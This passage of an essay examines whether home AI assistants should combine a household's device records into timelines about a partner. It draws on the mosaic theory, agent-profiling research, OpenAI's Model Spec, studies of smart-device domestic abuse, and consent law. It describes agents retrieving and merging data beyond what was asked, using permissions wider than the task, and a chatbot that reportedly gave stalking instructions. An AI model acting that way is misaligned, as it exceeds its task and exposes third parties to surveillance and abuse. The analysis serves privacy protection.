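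Jones and Carpenter each concerned one stream of data over several weeks or months, whereas Alex wants to combine several streams from one evening. A month of doorbell camera clips is closer to the facts of Jones than Tuesday's timeline is. If the mosaic reasoning is sound, a long summary of a single stream calls for as much care as combining data across devices, and a rule based on the number of devices would not cover it.

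### The objections of Sentelle and Kerr

Judge Sentelle, who disagreed with Ginsburg's ruling, argued that a driver has no expectation of privacy on the highway and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". Lawfare quotes him while defending the mosaic theory. The example of the overnight visitor helps show where he goes wrong. A clue that is worthless as evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any number of those multiply to 1. But the lock, speaker and motion sensor had ratios well above 1, and they looked harmless only because each was weak. Sentelle could fairly reply that he was adding up legal expectations and never claimed that the trips were uninformative. But his conclusion then depends on assuming that the law may look only at one trip at a time, which was the point in dispute.

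Kerr, a law professor who gave the theory its name, accepts the worry behind it but thinks courts should reject it, mainly because nobody knows how to apply it. If seven days of tracking counts as a search and the police track someone for ten, it is unclear whether a court must exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three. It is also unclear which techniques the court should count together. He expects the technology to be obsolete by the time judges work this out. He also objects that the theory relies on what people think is likely, when most people don't know how common surveillance is and may be guessing from television crime dramas. Finally, he fears the theory would discourage legislatures from writing better rules.

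The point about legislatures has little bearing on a company's rule for its own product, which the company can revise much faster than a court can revise its rules. Kerr's remark about expectations, though, describes Sam quite well. Someone who doesn't know what a lock and a thermostat reveal together hasn't accepted anything by not objecting.

An assistant faces almost the same difficulty in drawing a line. If it refuses to build the timeline but answers separate questions, Alex can ask who rang the bell at 7:40, then whether anyone moved around the living room afterwards, then when the front door next opened. Together, the answers make up the timeline. Kerr calls the courts' traditional method, which examines each step in isolation, the "sequential approach", and an assistant that judged each message separately would likewise miss what the answers reveal together. If it considers the whole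 conversation instead, someone has to decide how many innocent questions make a suspicious series, and a parent checking on the children could easily ask the same three.

Kerr himself suggests that courts identify particular acts that always count as a search, however little data they produce. The Supreme Court may have moved in that direction in June 2026 with *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had identified a bank robber through a geofence warrant, which makes a company disclose which phones were in an area at a given time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the justices ruled 6–3 that constitutional privacy protections cover this information. The government had sought only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling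 may end the mosaic theory in practice. If obtaining two hours of data is a search, courts have less need to decide how many days of data make a mosaic.

The same shift would make a rule for assistants easier to write. Whether someone spent the night with Sam is just as sensitive a fact when it comes from one hallway clip as when it comes from four devices. A rule could start from what an answer reveals about a person and treat merging data as one way to reach it. The rule would need no numerical threshold, but it would still have to address Alex's three questions.

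### How much did effort protect people?

The idea that effort protects privacy is older than the tracking cases. In 1989, the Supreme Court decided that the FBI could refuse to release people's "rap sheets", its compilations of their criminal records, under the Freedom of Information Act. Much of the content was already public. As Kerr recounts, the justices saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. This is closer to the assistant's position than Jones or Carpenter, because the FBI already held the records lawfully and had to decide whether to give a compilation to somebody who asked. (The people asking had not been able to open every record from their sofa, as Alex can.)

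Justice Alito observed in Jones that computers had made previously impractical surveillance "relatively easy and cheap". The Cato Institute defended Ginsburg's approach on similar grounds, arguing that technology now permits monitoring that would once have been too laborious and costly.

This describes the old limits on strangers and governments well, but it fits a home less well. People who live together notice two wine glasses in the sink, an unfamiliar coat, or a partner who is tired on a Wednesday morning, and they connect these details without effort. On nights when Alex was away, the obstacle used to be that no records existed. The camera and the lock already recorded those nights before the household had an assistant.

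The remaining work is reading the records, which takes longer when they cover a longer period. If one evening takes Alex half an hour, a month of evenings takes 15 hours, and hardly anyone would do that. An assistant can do either almost instantly. The argument from effort is therefore a much stronger reason for caution about combining Sam's records from the last month than those from Tuesday alone.

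Effort was also a poor filter, because it put off the idly curious but not someone determined to control a partner, who would spend the 15 hours. The most dangerous requesters often have other ways to get the data. This weakens the premise but doesn't defeat it, since some people start checking on a partner only because it has become easy, and may continue for the same reason.

### What an agent's work costs

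The best evidence that language models make it cheap to combine data about a person comes from research on profiling strangers. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that imitates someone trying to find out about a person they don't know. The agent typically starts with a full name and an employer or university. It then searches the public web, filters what it finds, reconciles conflicting evidence and writes a profile. The paper reports that each profile takes under ten minutes and costs less than $3, that over 90% of the facts are accurate, and that the agent does better than human analysts.

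One paper sorts the facts an AI agent can find about a person into three tiers: those a search engine can retrieve, those a model can infer from one source, and those that emerge only from several sources. In its example of the third tier, someone celebrates their first paper at a security conference by posting a screenshot with their name masked. Another of their posts recommends food near campus and shows the city, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and affiliations. Combining the posts with the list reveals the person's name, which appears in neither post.

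Chen and colleagues also examined the reaction to a real case in which AI search tools compiled information about students. A post about it drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments. Many commenters felt violated and helpless, even though individual details such as names and schools were often already public. This supports the idea that people object to the compilation itself, at least when a stranger can get it. However, commenters on one post are not a representative sample, and none was asked about a partner.

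The study shows that an agent can merge records for very little money, but it used only public traces, most of them in writing, so its figures can't be applied directly to a home. The assistant doesn't have to search for Sam or work out whether two records belong to the same household, because the records are timestamped and already belong to Alex's account. But its data is harder to interpret, since a motion reading contains far less information than a social media post and could equally come from Sam, a guest or a dog. An agent that gets nine facts in ten right about academics might do much worse at telling who slept where.

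Agents may also merge records without being asked. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents that work with data, points out that more autonomous agents choose which sources to join, and retrieve more than they return, without a person inspecting each step. Agents also often have broader permissions than a task requires. Suppose Alex asks whether the back door was open overnight. An agent might also check the motion sensor and Sam's phone, then add that the door was shut by 2 am, when Sam got home, although Alex hadn't asked about Sam.

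According to Lahjouji and Colaco, the two risks with the least protection are leaks that come from combining pieces of data and inferences that build up across sessions. Of the safeguards they review, only information-flow control covers both. It labels each piece of data, and the label stays with the data when the system combines it with other data. A "concerns Sam" label on the phone's location would carry over into any timeline that used that location. Movement in the living room is harder to label, because nobody can say whom it concerns until the assistant has drawn the inference that the label was supposed to control.

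### The requester already has the data

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that Alex already has the records, so a refusal would mainly slow Alex down. Most people who ask about their own front door have ordinary reasons and would resent being treated as suspects. If one assistant refuses, Alex can connect another company's agent to the same devices or paste the records into a chatbot. Sam, meanwhile, might believe the assistant offers some protection when it offers very little.

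OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, applies a version of this reasoning. It bars models from giving out some kinds of content, including private information about people, but makes an exception when a user supplies the material and wants it translated, summarised, classified or reformatted. For example, if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should comply. OpenAI reasons that if the user "already has access to a piece of content", transforming it adds minimal risk, and that many other tools can do this sort of work without advanced AI.

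It is unclear whether records that an assistant fetches from devices count as supplied by the user. The exception covers content the user has "directly provided", and a user can't use it to have the model retrieve restricted material from a link, title or reference. On that wording, an uploaded file qualifies, but a lock's log that the assistant retrieves over a connection does not. However, another part of the same document, on keeping users' information confidential, describes private content that a user has provided "via messages, files, or connectors". A home is a kind of connector, so OpenAI's usage leaves some room for argument. The word "directly" makes the narrower reading more natural, though the reason behind the exception partly supports including the log, since Alex does have access to it.

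The answer matters less because the exception has another limit. The model may output only material drawn from the user's input, and it must not "create or infer missing parts" of restricted content. Sorting the camera's and lock's entries by time is a transformation, but concluding that somebody stayed the night adds information that none of the entries contained. OpenAI presumably wrote this with dangerous instructions in mind more than household privacy, but the distinction suits the home well.

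The reasoning about risk also becomes weaker as the model does more of the analysis. Any spreadsheet program can sort a list by time, so an assistant that does it adds little. Few ordinary tools can read a month of clips, lock records and motion data and report on someone's relationships, so OpenAI's second reason, that people could do it without advanced AI, fails for the most revealing requests. Its first reason treats having access to records as the same as knowing what they imply, but if they were the same, Alex wouldn't need to ask.

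The wording discussed here dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI has updated the document at least twice since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update of 18 December 2025 mainly added principles for teenage users, and the update of 18 August 2026 covered topics including teenagers' relationships with assistants, false premises in questions and the limits of what a model can do. OpenAI doesn't mention the exception for transforming content in either summary, but both updates included small edits that it doesn't itemise.

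The objection therefore holds for many requests. If Alex wants Tuesday's doorbell clip, or the day's entries in order, refusing protects nobody. The objection is weakest when Alex wants a conclusion about Sam that would take skill or many hours to reach, or that is likely to be wrong. If Alex pastes the whole list from the Activity tab into a chat and asks the assistant to sort it by time, OpenAI's exception plainly covers the request. But if Alex then asks who stayed the night, the assistant would be making an inference about Sam, even though Alex supplied all the text.

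## How smart-home devices are used in domestic abuse

Telling Alex who stayed the night may cause nothing worse than awkwardness if Alex is merely curious, but it could put Sam in danger if Alex is trying to control Sam. Researchers have documented many cases of people using household devices against a partner, though the most detailed accounts date from before assistants could interpret what the devices record.

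### Why monitoring matters to a controlling partner

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, defines coercive control in *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026) as a pattern of abusive behaviour over time that creates fear and denies a person independence within a relationship. The pattern may or may not include physical violence. Coercive control carried out with phones, accounts or connected devices is also technology-facilitated abuse.

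An abuser who sets rules for a partner needs to know whether the partner follows them. If Alex has told Sam not to see a certain friend, Alex has to find out whether the friend came over. Once Sam expects Alex to check, Alex may not need to threaten Sam again. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori et al., 2023) quotes an advocate for abuse victims who said that some victims can only keep "watching what you say and do", because for them it is a matter of life and death.

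Abusers can also use mundane information. In another case from the same study, an abuser learned from a smart speaker when the victim would be at the grocery store, then confronted them there. A rule based only on how sensitive an answer is would probably have allowed this one.

Coercive control is also hard to spot from one request. Partners who get on well ask each other who was at the door and what time they got home. Whether such questions are abusive depends on how often Alex asks them and what happens to Sam afterwards. An assistant could detect that Alex asks every night, but it would seldom have evidence of what happens to Sam.

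Alex might not recognise the behaviour as abuse either. eSafety's research found that approval of behaviour such as tracking a partner's location was higher among men, younger people and those from linguistically diverse backgrounds. The regulator also says young people may see this kind of attention as a sign of love.

### Two studies of abuse with smart devices

Nobody keeps a register of abuse involving smart devices, so Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues searched the web for accounts of it for their paper *Abuse Vectors*. In October 2021 they ran 25,000 Google searches combining devices, kinds of people and phrases about spying or revenge, such as "spy on wife using camera". The searches returned 70,399 different pages. After a classifier removed many irrelevant ones, the researchers examined 320 pages and found 162 that discussed someone deliberately using a smart device against another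 person. These pages included news stories, posts by worried victims, advertisements for spy equipment, and questions from people who wanted to do the spying.

Those pages mention 32 types of device. About three quarters of the pages concern intimate partners, and eight mention hired workers such as nannies. The counts don't measure how common each kind of abuse is, because the researchers searched for spying and included any method that seemed plausible, whether or not anyone had used it.

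The researchers sorted what they found into four patterns, based on whether the victim knows where the device is, whether the abuser owns or shares it, and whether the abuser is using its main function.

| Pattern | What defines it | Example | Remedy the researchers propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert spying | The victim doesn't know that the device is there, or where it is | A camera hidden in a girlfriend's apartment | Tools that detect hidden devices |
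| Unauthorised access | The abuser uses a known device that isn't theirs, or no longer is | Someone who has moved out changes an ex-partner's thermostat | Easier ways to revoke access |
| Repurposing | The abuser owns or shares the device and exploits a side feature | Eavesdropping through a speaker's intercom | Finding and closing such gaps before release |
| Intended use | The abuser owns or shares the device and uses its main function | Watching a partner on a security camera | Shared control, clear notifications and activity logs |

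Alex's doorbell, lock and thermostat fall under intended use. The researchers consider this the hardest pattern to prevent, since a manufacturer can't remove a camera's ability to record. An assistant may be easier to change. The researchers count a function as a main one if the product would be unusable without it, and Gemini for Home would still be useful if it declined to reconstruct a partner's evening. By that test, Alex's request is closer to repurposing, which they would remedy by closing the gap. The argument is weaker for Home Brief, because its main function is to describe what people did in front of the cameras.

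The interview study covers fewer cases in more detail. Between June 2022 and April 2023, Stephenson and colleagues interviewed three victims and 17 advocates, who help victims with matters such as safety plans and court hearings. The interviewees described 39 instances of abuse. The researchers recruited all 20 through eight US support organisations, most of them in the Midwest, so the numbers below cover only abuse this group had come across. The last column is a judgement about current products and doesn't come from the study.

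| How the abuser watched the victim | Participants who described it (of 20) | Could a home assistant read this data? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trackers in cars, bags or toys | 14 | Usually not |
| Hidden cameras | 13 | Only if the abuser connects them |
| Cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the victim knew about | 11 | Yes |
| Logs and alerts from alarms, garage doors or motion-activated lights | 5 | Yes |
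| Known cameras or doorbells, after the abuser had moved out | 4 | Yes, while the account still works |
| Data from smart TVs, routers or speakers | 3 | Some of it |
| A smart car's app | 1 | Only if someone connects the car |

Abusers most often used hidden trackers and hidden cameras, and a rule against the household's assistant combining data across devices would have done little for those victims. Such a rule could help more where the abuser used the home's own cameras and logs. Abusers also used devices to torment people. About a third of the participants described disturbances such as flickering lights or changing temperatures, and one abuser locked the victim out of the house by changing the code on a shared smart lock.

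### Who installs the devices and holds the account

Abusers who live with their victims rarely need to hack anything. Stephenson and colleagues cite earlier research by Geeng and Roesner, who found that the person who installs a home's devices has the most control over them. Stephenson and colleagues also note in the web study that many devices at the time required a single administrator account. In abusive homes, the abuser usually held it. *Cyber Violence Against Women*, an account by the Austrian university HCW of its research, points out that a partner is more likely than a stranger to know the victim's passwords.

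Victims often agreed to the devices. Some couples in the interview study had bought a camera together to keep an eye on a child or a pet. In another case, an abuser put cameras around the house and claimed they were there to protect the family.

One victim stayed in the family home with the children after separating from an abusive partner. He had said he couldn't access the Ring doorbell from his phone, but the victim found the phone among its authorised devices. The doorbell was linked to his account, and Amazon told the victim that unlinking it would require his password. The victim also learned that the divorce court would have to decide who controlled the smart bulbs. Ring logged when someone watched live video, but the log didn't name the viewer, and any user could delete it.

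Court orders don't always end this access. An advocate told the interviewers about a man whom a court had barred from the family home. He kept accessing recordings from the Alexa device inside and used the account to send deliveries there, which led to many more charges of bail jumping. New York courts can order an abuser to stop controlling a victim's connected devices remotely, but they rarely do, according to Stephenson and colleagues. Frauenhauskoordinierung (2026), a German association for women's shelters, reports that abusers also use location trackers and shared cloud accounts to find and monitor women who have fled to a shelter.

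Victims who cut off an abuser's access take a risk. About half of the interview participants said the abuser might notice, and some abusers retaliate or start again. After police helped one woman remove a tracker from her car, a new one appeared within days, and over several months she ended up with more than ten. Many victims therefore leave the devices as they are.

### How common it is

Surveys of technology-facilitated abuse often group smart-home devices with phones and social media. eSafety cites a representative survey of over 4,500 Australian adults, 51% of whom had experienced technology-facilitated abuse at least once. Of those, 37% said it had happened in a current or former intimate relationship, or about 19% of everyone surveyed. These figures don't measure how often abuse happens through household devices, because technology-facilitated abuse also includes harassment and the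 misuse of intimate images. In another study eSafety cites, 42% of women who reported coercive control said their partner had abused or threatened them online or had used technology to control or stalk them.

*Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports a German pilot survey in which 175 professionals at women's shelters and advice centres estimated that 51% of their consultations had involved digital abuse. The Australian figure is also 51%, but the two can't be compared because the German one is a share of consultations with people already seeking protection. In 90% of the cases, the abuser had got into the victim's devices or online accounts. Smart-home devices played a part in 3.2%. If that is a share of the digital cases, it is about one in 60 consultations overall.

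The survey was conducted by people who advise shelters on digital abuse, and they think it missed some cases because professionals can record only what they recognise or ask about. The undercount is probably larger for smart-home devices than for phones, since about half of the participants in the American interviews said that household devices fade into the background and victims don't think of them as a threat. Still, the undercount would have to be enormous for smart-home devices to be involved in as many cases as phones and accounts.

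The 90% figure also raises a problem for assistants. An abuser who can sign in to Sam's account can question any assistant connected to it, and the assistant may take the abuser for Sam. "Where was I on Tuesday evening?" would then look like a harmless request, because the account holder, the requester and the subject would all appear to be Sam. Schwarzbeck's article doesn't mention assistants, but many abusers already have the access that creates this risk.

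### One device or several

Most of the abuse in these studies requires only one device or account. In a case from the web study, a court found a man guilty of eavesdropping on his victim through a wall-mounted iPad that controlled the smart home. A doorbell camera alone can reveal who visits a house. Stephenson and colleagues warn that this can endanger the visitor as well as the victim, especially when the abuser suspects infidelity. A rule that covered only combining data across devices would therefore not address most of the reported abuse.

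However, the interview study may understate how often abusers use several devices together, because the researchers defined an instance as one victim, one device and one type of abuse. If an abuser checks the garage door and then the alarm to see whether someone has gone out, that counts as two instances, and the total doesn't show that the devices were used together. One of the three victims did describe such a combination, of cameras, a smart garage door and an alarm system that all reported to their partner, and called living with it "the equivalent of feeling like you're in jail".

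The web study suggests that such a combination could reveal most of a person's day. Locks, motion sensors and doorbells record when someone comes and goes, and a thermostat, fridge or smart mattress can indicate when they get home, eat or go to bed. An abuser with access to all of these would have had to piece the day together by hand from several apps.

### What an assistant would add

None of this evidence shows an abuser using an assistant to combine records. Stephenson and colleagues gathered both sets of material well before Google and Amazon rebuilt their assistants on language models. eSafety's AI examples are a chatbot that gave advice on stalking and researchers who hijacked smart devices through calendar invitations. Any claim about what an assistant would change in an abusive home is therefore an inference from how abusers behave without one.

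The saving in time and skill would matter more to an abuser who wants to work out a partner's routine from a lock, an alarm and a thermostat than to one who only watches a doorbell camera, for whom it would make little difference.

An assistant could also search past records. One page in the web study describes a woman who went through the command history of her Amazon Echo for evidence that her partner was unfaithful. She may not have been an abuser, and many people who do this wouldn't think of themselves as one. With an assistant, she could have searched months of records from every device in the home. Unlike footage from a hidden camera, which begins only when someone installs it, a household's ordinary records may already cover a long period when the subject had no reason to be careful.

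Standing alerts may be the most serious addition. The victim with the garage door and the alarm system turned off the alarm's notifications before leaving home so that their partner would be slower to notice. This affected only one system. If an assistant had also been monitoring the front door and the cameras, it might still have alerted the partner, and it could even have reported the missing alarm notifications as unusual.

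An assistant could also help victims by keeping a record of who asked what. When Alex scrolls through the Activity tab instead, Sam may have no way to prove it. Stephenson and colleagues want devices to keep logs that name the user and that nobody can delete, which would give victims the proof they usually lack. They also warn that abusers could use such logs for further surveillance. A log would help Sam only if Sam could read it, and in most homes that depends on the account holder.

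In eSafety's example, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly gave step-by-step instructions when asked how to stalk an ex. eSafety doesn't compare Grok with other chatbots, so the example can't show whether it was unusual. That request should be easy to refuse because the user states the aim. Alex's question about Tuesday night gives no sign of harmful intent, so a chatbot that reliably refuses to help a declared stalker might still answer it.

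### Victims use the same devices

Getting rid of the devices can leave a victim worse off. One woman in the interview study thought about removing the smart lights her abuser was manipulating, but she needed some light to feel comfortable and sleep. Another victim expected the partner to replace a discarded security system, at a cost the household couldn't afford.

Victims also need evidence. One who tried to file paperwork against an abuser found that nobody took an interest unless there were visible injuries. An advocate advised a client who had found a tracker to keep it as evidence but not carry it with her. Records of device abuse can support a stalking case by showing that separate incidents form a pattern.

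Gathering that evidence may itself require combining data across devices. One advocate described a woman whose partner was harassing her through a smart thermostat. She was sure it was him but couldn't prove it, because the thermostat didn't show who had changed the temperature. An assistant might have helped by matching the changes to when he was signed in or away from home. The result would be a timeline of her partner's movements and actions, made without his knowledge, much like the one Alex wants of Sam's evening. An assistant that refused every such request couldn't help her, but an exception for anyone who mentions safety would also cover the man who said his cameras were protecting the family.

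Even asking a device about surveillance can be risky for a victim. eSafety warns that abusers may become more abusive if they learn that someone is seeking help. If Sam asks the kitchen speaker whether anyone has been watching the doorbell camera, the question may be saved in a history that Alex can open.

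## Who can give permission

If Sam objected to Wednesday's question, Alex could reply "they're my devices", "it's my account" or "I live here too". All three claims are true, but they justify different things. The parent of a small child could add "I'm responsible for you", which Alex can't say to Sam. People easily confuse the four because one person in a home can often make them all.

| Standing | What it allows | Someone who may have only this |
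|---|---|---|
| Owning the device | Moving it, removing it or selling it | A landlord who fitted the smart lock |
| Controlling the account | Opening the records and changing the settings | A former partner who has moved out but can still sign in |
| Living in the home | Knowing who comes into shared rooms, and having a say in what records them | Sam |
| Authority over the subject | Making some decisions for that person | A parent whose young child is staying with the other parent |

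If owning a device entitled someone to whatever it reveals about other people, Sam's privacy would depend on who bought each device. Had Sam paid for the thermostat, Alex could learn everything about Tuesday except what its motion sensor recorded. As the camera's owner, Alex can tell a guest that there is one in the hall and let them decide whether to come in. Sam would have to move out to refuse, so the same choice means little to Sam.

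Control of the account is an even weaker basis for permission, since it often reflects only who did the setup. If account control counted as permission, the assistant would have to give a former partner who still had a working login the same answers as before the break-up.

Alex's best claim comes from living in the house, since anyone who sleeps there has an interest in knowing whether a stranger has been inside. But Sam lives there too, so Sam has as much right to know about Alex's evenings as Alex has to know about Sam's. The claim is also limited to the house, so it may cover the fact that somebody visited, but it hardly covers what the visit suggests about Sam's friendships, and it doesn't cover Sam's phone when Sam is across town. Alex needs Sam's agreement for those things.

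### Does agreeing to each device cover the combination?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its final guidance on smart-home products in June 2026. One part, *How do we ensure our IoT products process information lawfully?*, explains what makes consent valid. (IoT, the internet of things, means connected devices.) People must know what information a company wants, why it wants it, and what follows from agreeing. They must be able to refuse without suffering for it, choose separately for each purpose, and withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Silence and default settings don't count as consent.

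These rules apply to companies, not couples, but they describe fairly well what makes anyone's consent meaningful. By this standard, Sam may never have consented to the devices, because Alex probably tapped "agree" for both of them. Impact Research's *IoT citizen jury report* for the ICO found that participants struggled to engage with consent choices during set-up and made them on behalf of others.

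Suppose Sam agreed to each device, knowing what it recorded. The lock was for getting in without a key, the doorbell for stolen parcels, and location sharing for a breakdown at night. None of those purposes includes finding out who Sam sees. The ICO advises companies to consider asking for permission again when a user turns on a feature that needs more types of information for a new purpose, or when an update changes how a product uses personal information. A timeline of Tuesday is a new use of the existing sensors, though a vendor could object that it needs no additional ones.

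Asking Sam about every question would also fail. The ICO warns that people who get too many requests learn to accept without thinking, and that repeated requests are unlikely to produce valid consent. Sam might start approving everything unread, or Alex might wear Sam down by asking every evening. A standing agreement would work better. They could agree that either may ask whether anyone has been in the house, and that neither may ask about the other's phone. They would have to revisit the agreement as the products changed, because Sam's consent to a doorbell that labels its clips "person" doesn't cover one that names the guest.

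Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it. Sam can stop sharing the phone's location from the phone, but has to ask Alex to switch off anything else. If Alex intends to look at the data even if Sam says no, Alex isn't asking for consent. The ICO tells companies not to ask for consent in that situation, because the person has no real choice.

Even if Sam gave free and well-informed consent, the visitor would not have consented. The Korean families Lee and colleagues interviewed struggled to identify who should consent when data represents several people. The researchers suggest software called an "OurAgent" that would mediate a household's preferences and take account of people who can't speak up. It might help housemates who trust one another, but somebody would still have to administer it, and in Alex's home that would probably be Alex.

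### When refusing is dangerous

Saying yes is evidence that a person is willing only if they would have said no otherwise. If Sam is afraid of Alex, Sam will agree either way, so the assistant can't tell from the answer whether Sam is willing.

In *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, warns prosecutors that victims can appear to collude with abuse or consent to it. The CPS suggests they may do this to cope or to reduce the risk to themselves or their children. Employers can also make people appear to consent. One UK domestic worker interviewed by He and colleagues had seen an employer slap a co-worker and then demand to check her phone, after watching her use it on camera. When the employer demanded to check the interviewed worker's phone, she handed it over immediately.

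Economic dependence can make refusal risky even without violence, as it did for the migrant workers who feared losing their visas. He and colleagues call such workers' consent to surveillance "largely nominal". That consent deserves little weight, but a dependent person can sometimes consent. Many people earn less than their partner, or nothing, and would be insulted to hear that their agreement doesn't count. How much it counts depends on what would happen to them if they refused.

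If the assistant asks Sam directly and Alex can read the reply, Alex can see Sam refuse, which could put Sam in more danger than if the assistant hadn't asked. A refusal is still much better evidence of what Sam wants than agreement, because someone under pressure to agree has little reason to pretend to object.

### What each relationship allows

Neither partner in a couple has authority over the other. Partners can reasonably expect honesty from each other. If Sam hides something that Alex ought to know, Alex has a grievance against Sam, but that doesn't by itself entitle Alex to get the information from the thermostat. The College of Policing, quoted by the CPS, says that in many relationships one partner sometimes decides for the other, but in an abusive one the dominant partner's decisions can become rules, with consequences for breaking them.

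Parents have authority over young children because a small child can't judge the risks and the parents are responsible for the child's safety. In the UK, a company that relies on consent to process the data of a child under 13 must get a parent's authorisation. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, considers consent the wrong legal basis in its example of a GPS tracker for an eight-year-old, because the product can't work without the child's location. But parents have this authority for the child's benefit, and it doesn't extend to everyone near the child. If separated parents share a tracker, one of them could use it to work out where the other spent the weekend.

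Parents' authority to give permission shrinks during the teenage years, with no clear date on which it ends. Children can consent to data processing by an online service at 13, but their parents may still ask where they are. A 13-year-old in the Korean interviews told Lee and colleagues, "It doesn't feel right if I don't know what's recorded about me." That is a modest request, and a parent can easily meet it while still checking that he got home. Reconstructing whom he talked to all evening needs a better reason, such as a specific danger. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), an interview study with users, developers and regulators, suggests that an assistant could adjust permissions as children gain autonomy. Otherwise, most households would keep the settings a parent chose when the child was much younger.

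An adult child caring for a parent with dementia often controls the account in a house that the parent owns and lives in. Being someone's son or daughter gives no authority over them. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, others must presume that an adult can make a decision until they establish otherwise. They must also consider each decision separately, so someone who can no longer manage money may still be able to say whether they want a camera in the bedroom. Anyone who decides for them must act in their best interests and consider less restrictive options. One of the domestic workers had taken a roughly similar approach with a camera in a parent's home. It was on standby most of the time, switched on when it detected someone, and pointed away from the parent's private spaces and the neighbours. A care arrangement like that would justify an alert about a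 fall, but not a report to one sibling on how often another visits.

Housemates are equals and may not like each other. Each has a fair claim to know about break-ins and strangers in the shared rooms, but almost no claim to know about the others' love lives. If Alex and Sam were only sharing the rent, Alex's interest in a missing laptop would be just as strong, but Alex couldn't argue that couples should be open with each other. Even a landlord who owns the lock has less standing than either of them.

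An employer may supervise work, which gives them some authority over a nanny during working hours. That authority shouldn't extend to the room where a live-in worker sleeps, but He and colleagues interviewed one worker who had found cameras in hers, and her contract hadn't mentioned any cameras in the house. The authority should also end with the job. Another worker found a predecessor's name still stored in the employer's speaker and wondered what data about her would remain there. Vague contract terms make these limits hard to enforce, since a term like "CCTV" can cover cameras that interpret sound and behaviour without making that clear. One participant proposed that employers get written consent to recording and delete the videos when the employment ends.

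Hosts decide who comes in and on what terms, and a guest who dislikes the terms can leave. This gives a host some authority over the visit but none over the guest. One of the Korean fathers told Lee and colleagues, "Bystanders didn't agree to be part of the system," and another accepted that guests have rights over their data. Sam was the host on Tuesday night. Alex had not invited the visitor, made any agreement with them, or told them about the motion sensor.

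### Household data in European and English law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, exempts personal data that an individual handles for purely personal or household activity, and the UK's version has the same exemption. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *What is the household exemption?*, adds that the individual must not use the data commercially or make it public. The law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, according to gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*. So Google can have duties towards Sam's visitor even if Alex has none.

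The exemption for household activity is narrower than it sounds. František Ryneš, a Czech man whose family had been attacked several times, put up a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. In October 2007 someone broke a window with a catapult, and the footage helped identify two suspects. One of them challenged the filming, and the Czech data protection office fined Ryneš. The EU's highest court held that filming a public space isn't a purely household activity, according to its summary of the ruling, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014). It added that national courts could weigh Ryneš's interest in protecting his family, and that such an interest can justify filming without consent. The ruling applied the law that preceded the GDPR.

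If Alex's doorbell films the pavement, the GDPR may therefore apply to its clips, while the lock and the indoor motion sensor probably remain exempt. The ruling doesn't settle what happens when an assistant combines data from all three. The exemption may also not cover data about domestic workers. The law firm Withers argues in *How commercial are your household activities?* that employers can't rely on the exemption for these workers, because they come to the home to do a paid job, and must inform them about the processing.

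In October 2021, an English court considered Mary Fairhurst's claim against her neighbour Jon Woodard over his Ring doorbell and cameras. She won on both harassment and data protection (Preston, 2021, *Fairhurst v Woodard, Neighbour CCTV harassment and data protection claim succeeds*). Sound was part of the problem. According to the County Court's *Fairhurst v Woodard*, a solicitor tested the microphones by counting aloud as he walked away, and found that a Ring doorbell captured speech reliably at up to about 68 feet. Fairhurst's whole house was within that distance of Woodard's doorbell. The judge accepted the test as rough but the best evidence available. Owners couldn't switch off the audio on these devices until a 2020 update.

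The case also shows how little a visitor can do about being recorded. A man who looked after Fairhurst's house while she was away testified that police had received evidence, including footage, of his visits on six dates. When he asked Woodard for the footage, Woodard denied holding any of his personal data. Saunders' *GDPR vs Ring Doorbells* points out that a County Court decision doesn't bind other courts. The dispute was also between separate households, so the case offers only indirect help to Sam, who lives in the house with the doorbell.

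The law on coercive control is closer to Sam's position. Since 2015, controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship has been a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. The prosecution must prove that the behaviour was repeated or continuous, that it had a serious effect on the victim, and that the offender knew or should have known it would. A serious effect means that the victim feared violence at least twice, or suffered alarm or distress that substantially disrupted their daily life, for example because they stopped seeing friends. The CPS's examples of relevant behaviour include monitoring someone's time and using smart devices to control them.

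Alex's single question on Wednesday wouldn't meet that test. A year of such questions might, if Sam had stopped having people over because of them. The CPS tells prosecutors to look for a pattern, and lists doorbell footage and smart speaker evidence among the things that could prove one. The accused can argue that they reasonably acted in the victim's best interests, but not if the victim feared violence. The offence covers former partners and relatives even if they live apart. It doesn't cover housemates or employers who have no such tie, and the statute exempts people responsible for a child under 16.

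### American rules on recording

In the United States, the most relevant rules concern recorded speech. The federal Wiretap Act lets people record a conversation if they take part in it or have one participant's consent, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California, Florida, Washington and several other states generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent. Alex would probably break federal law by leaving a microphone to record Sam and the visitor while Alex was out. These rules don't apply to motion logs or lock histories, which contain no conversation.

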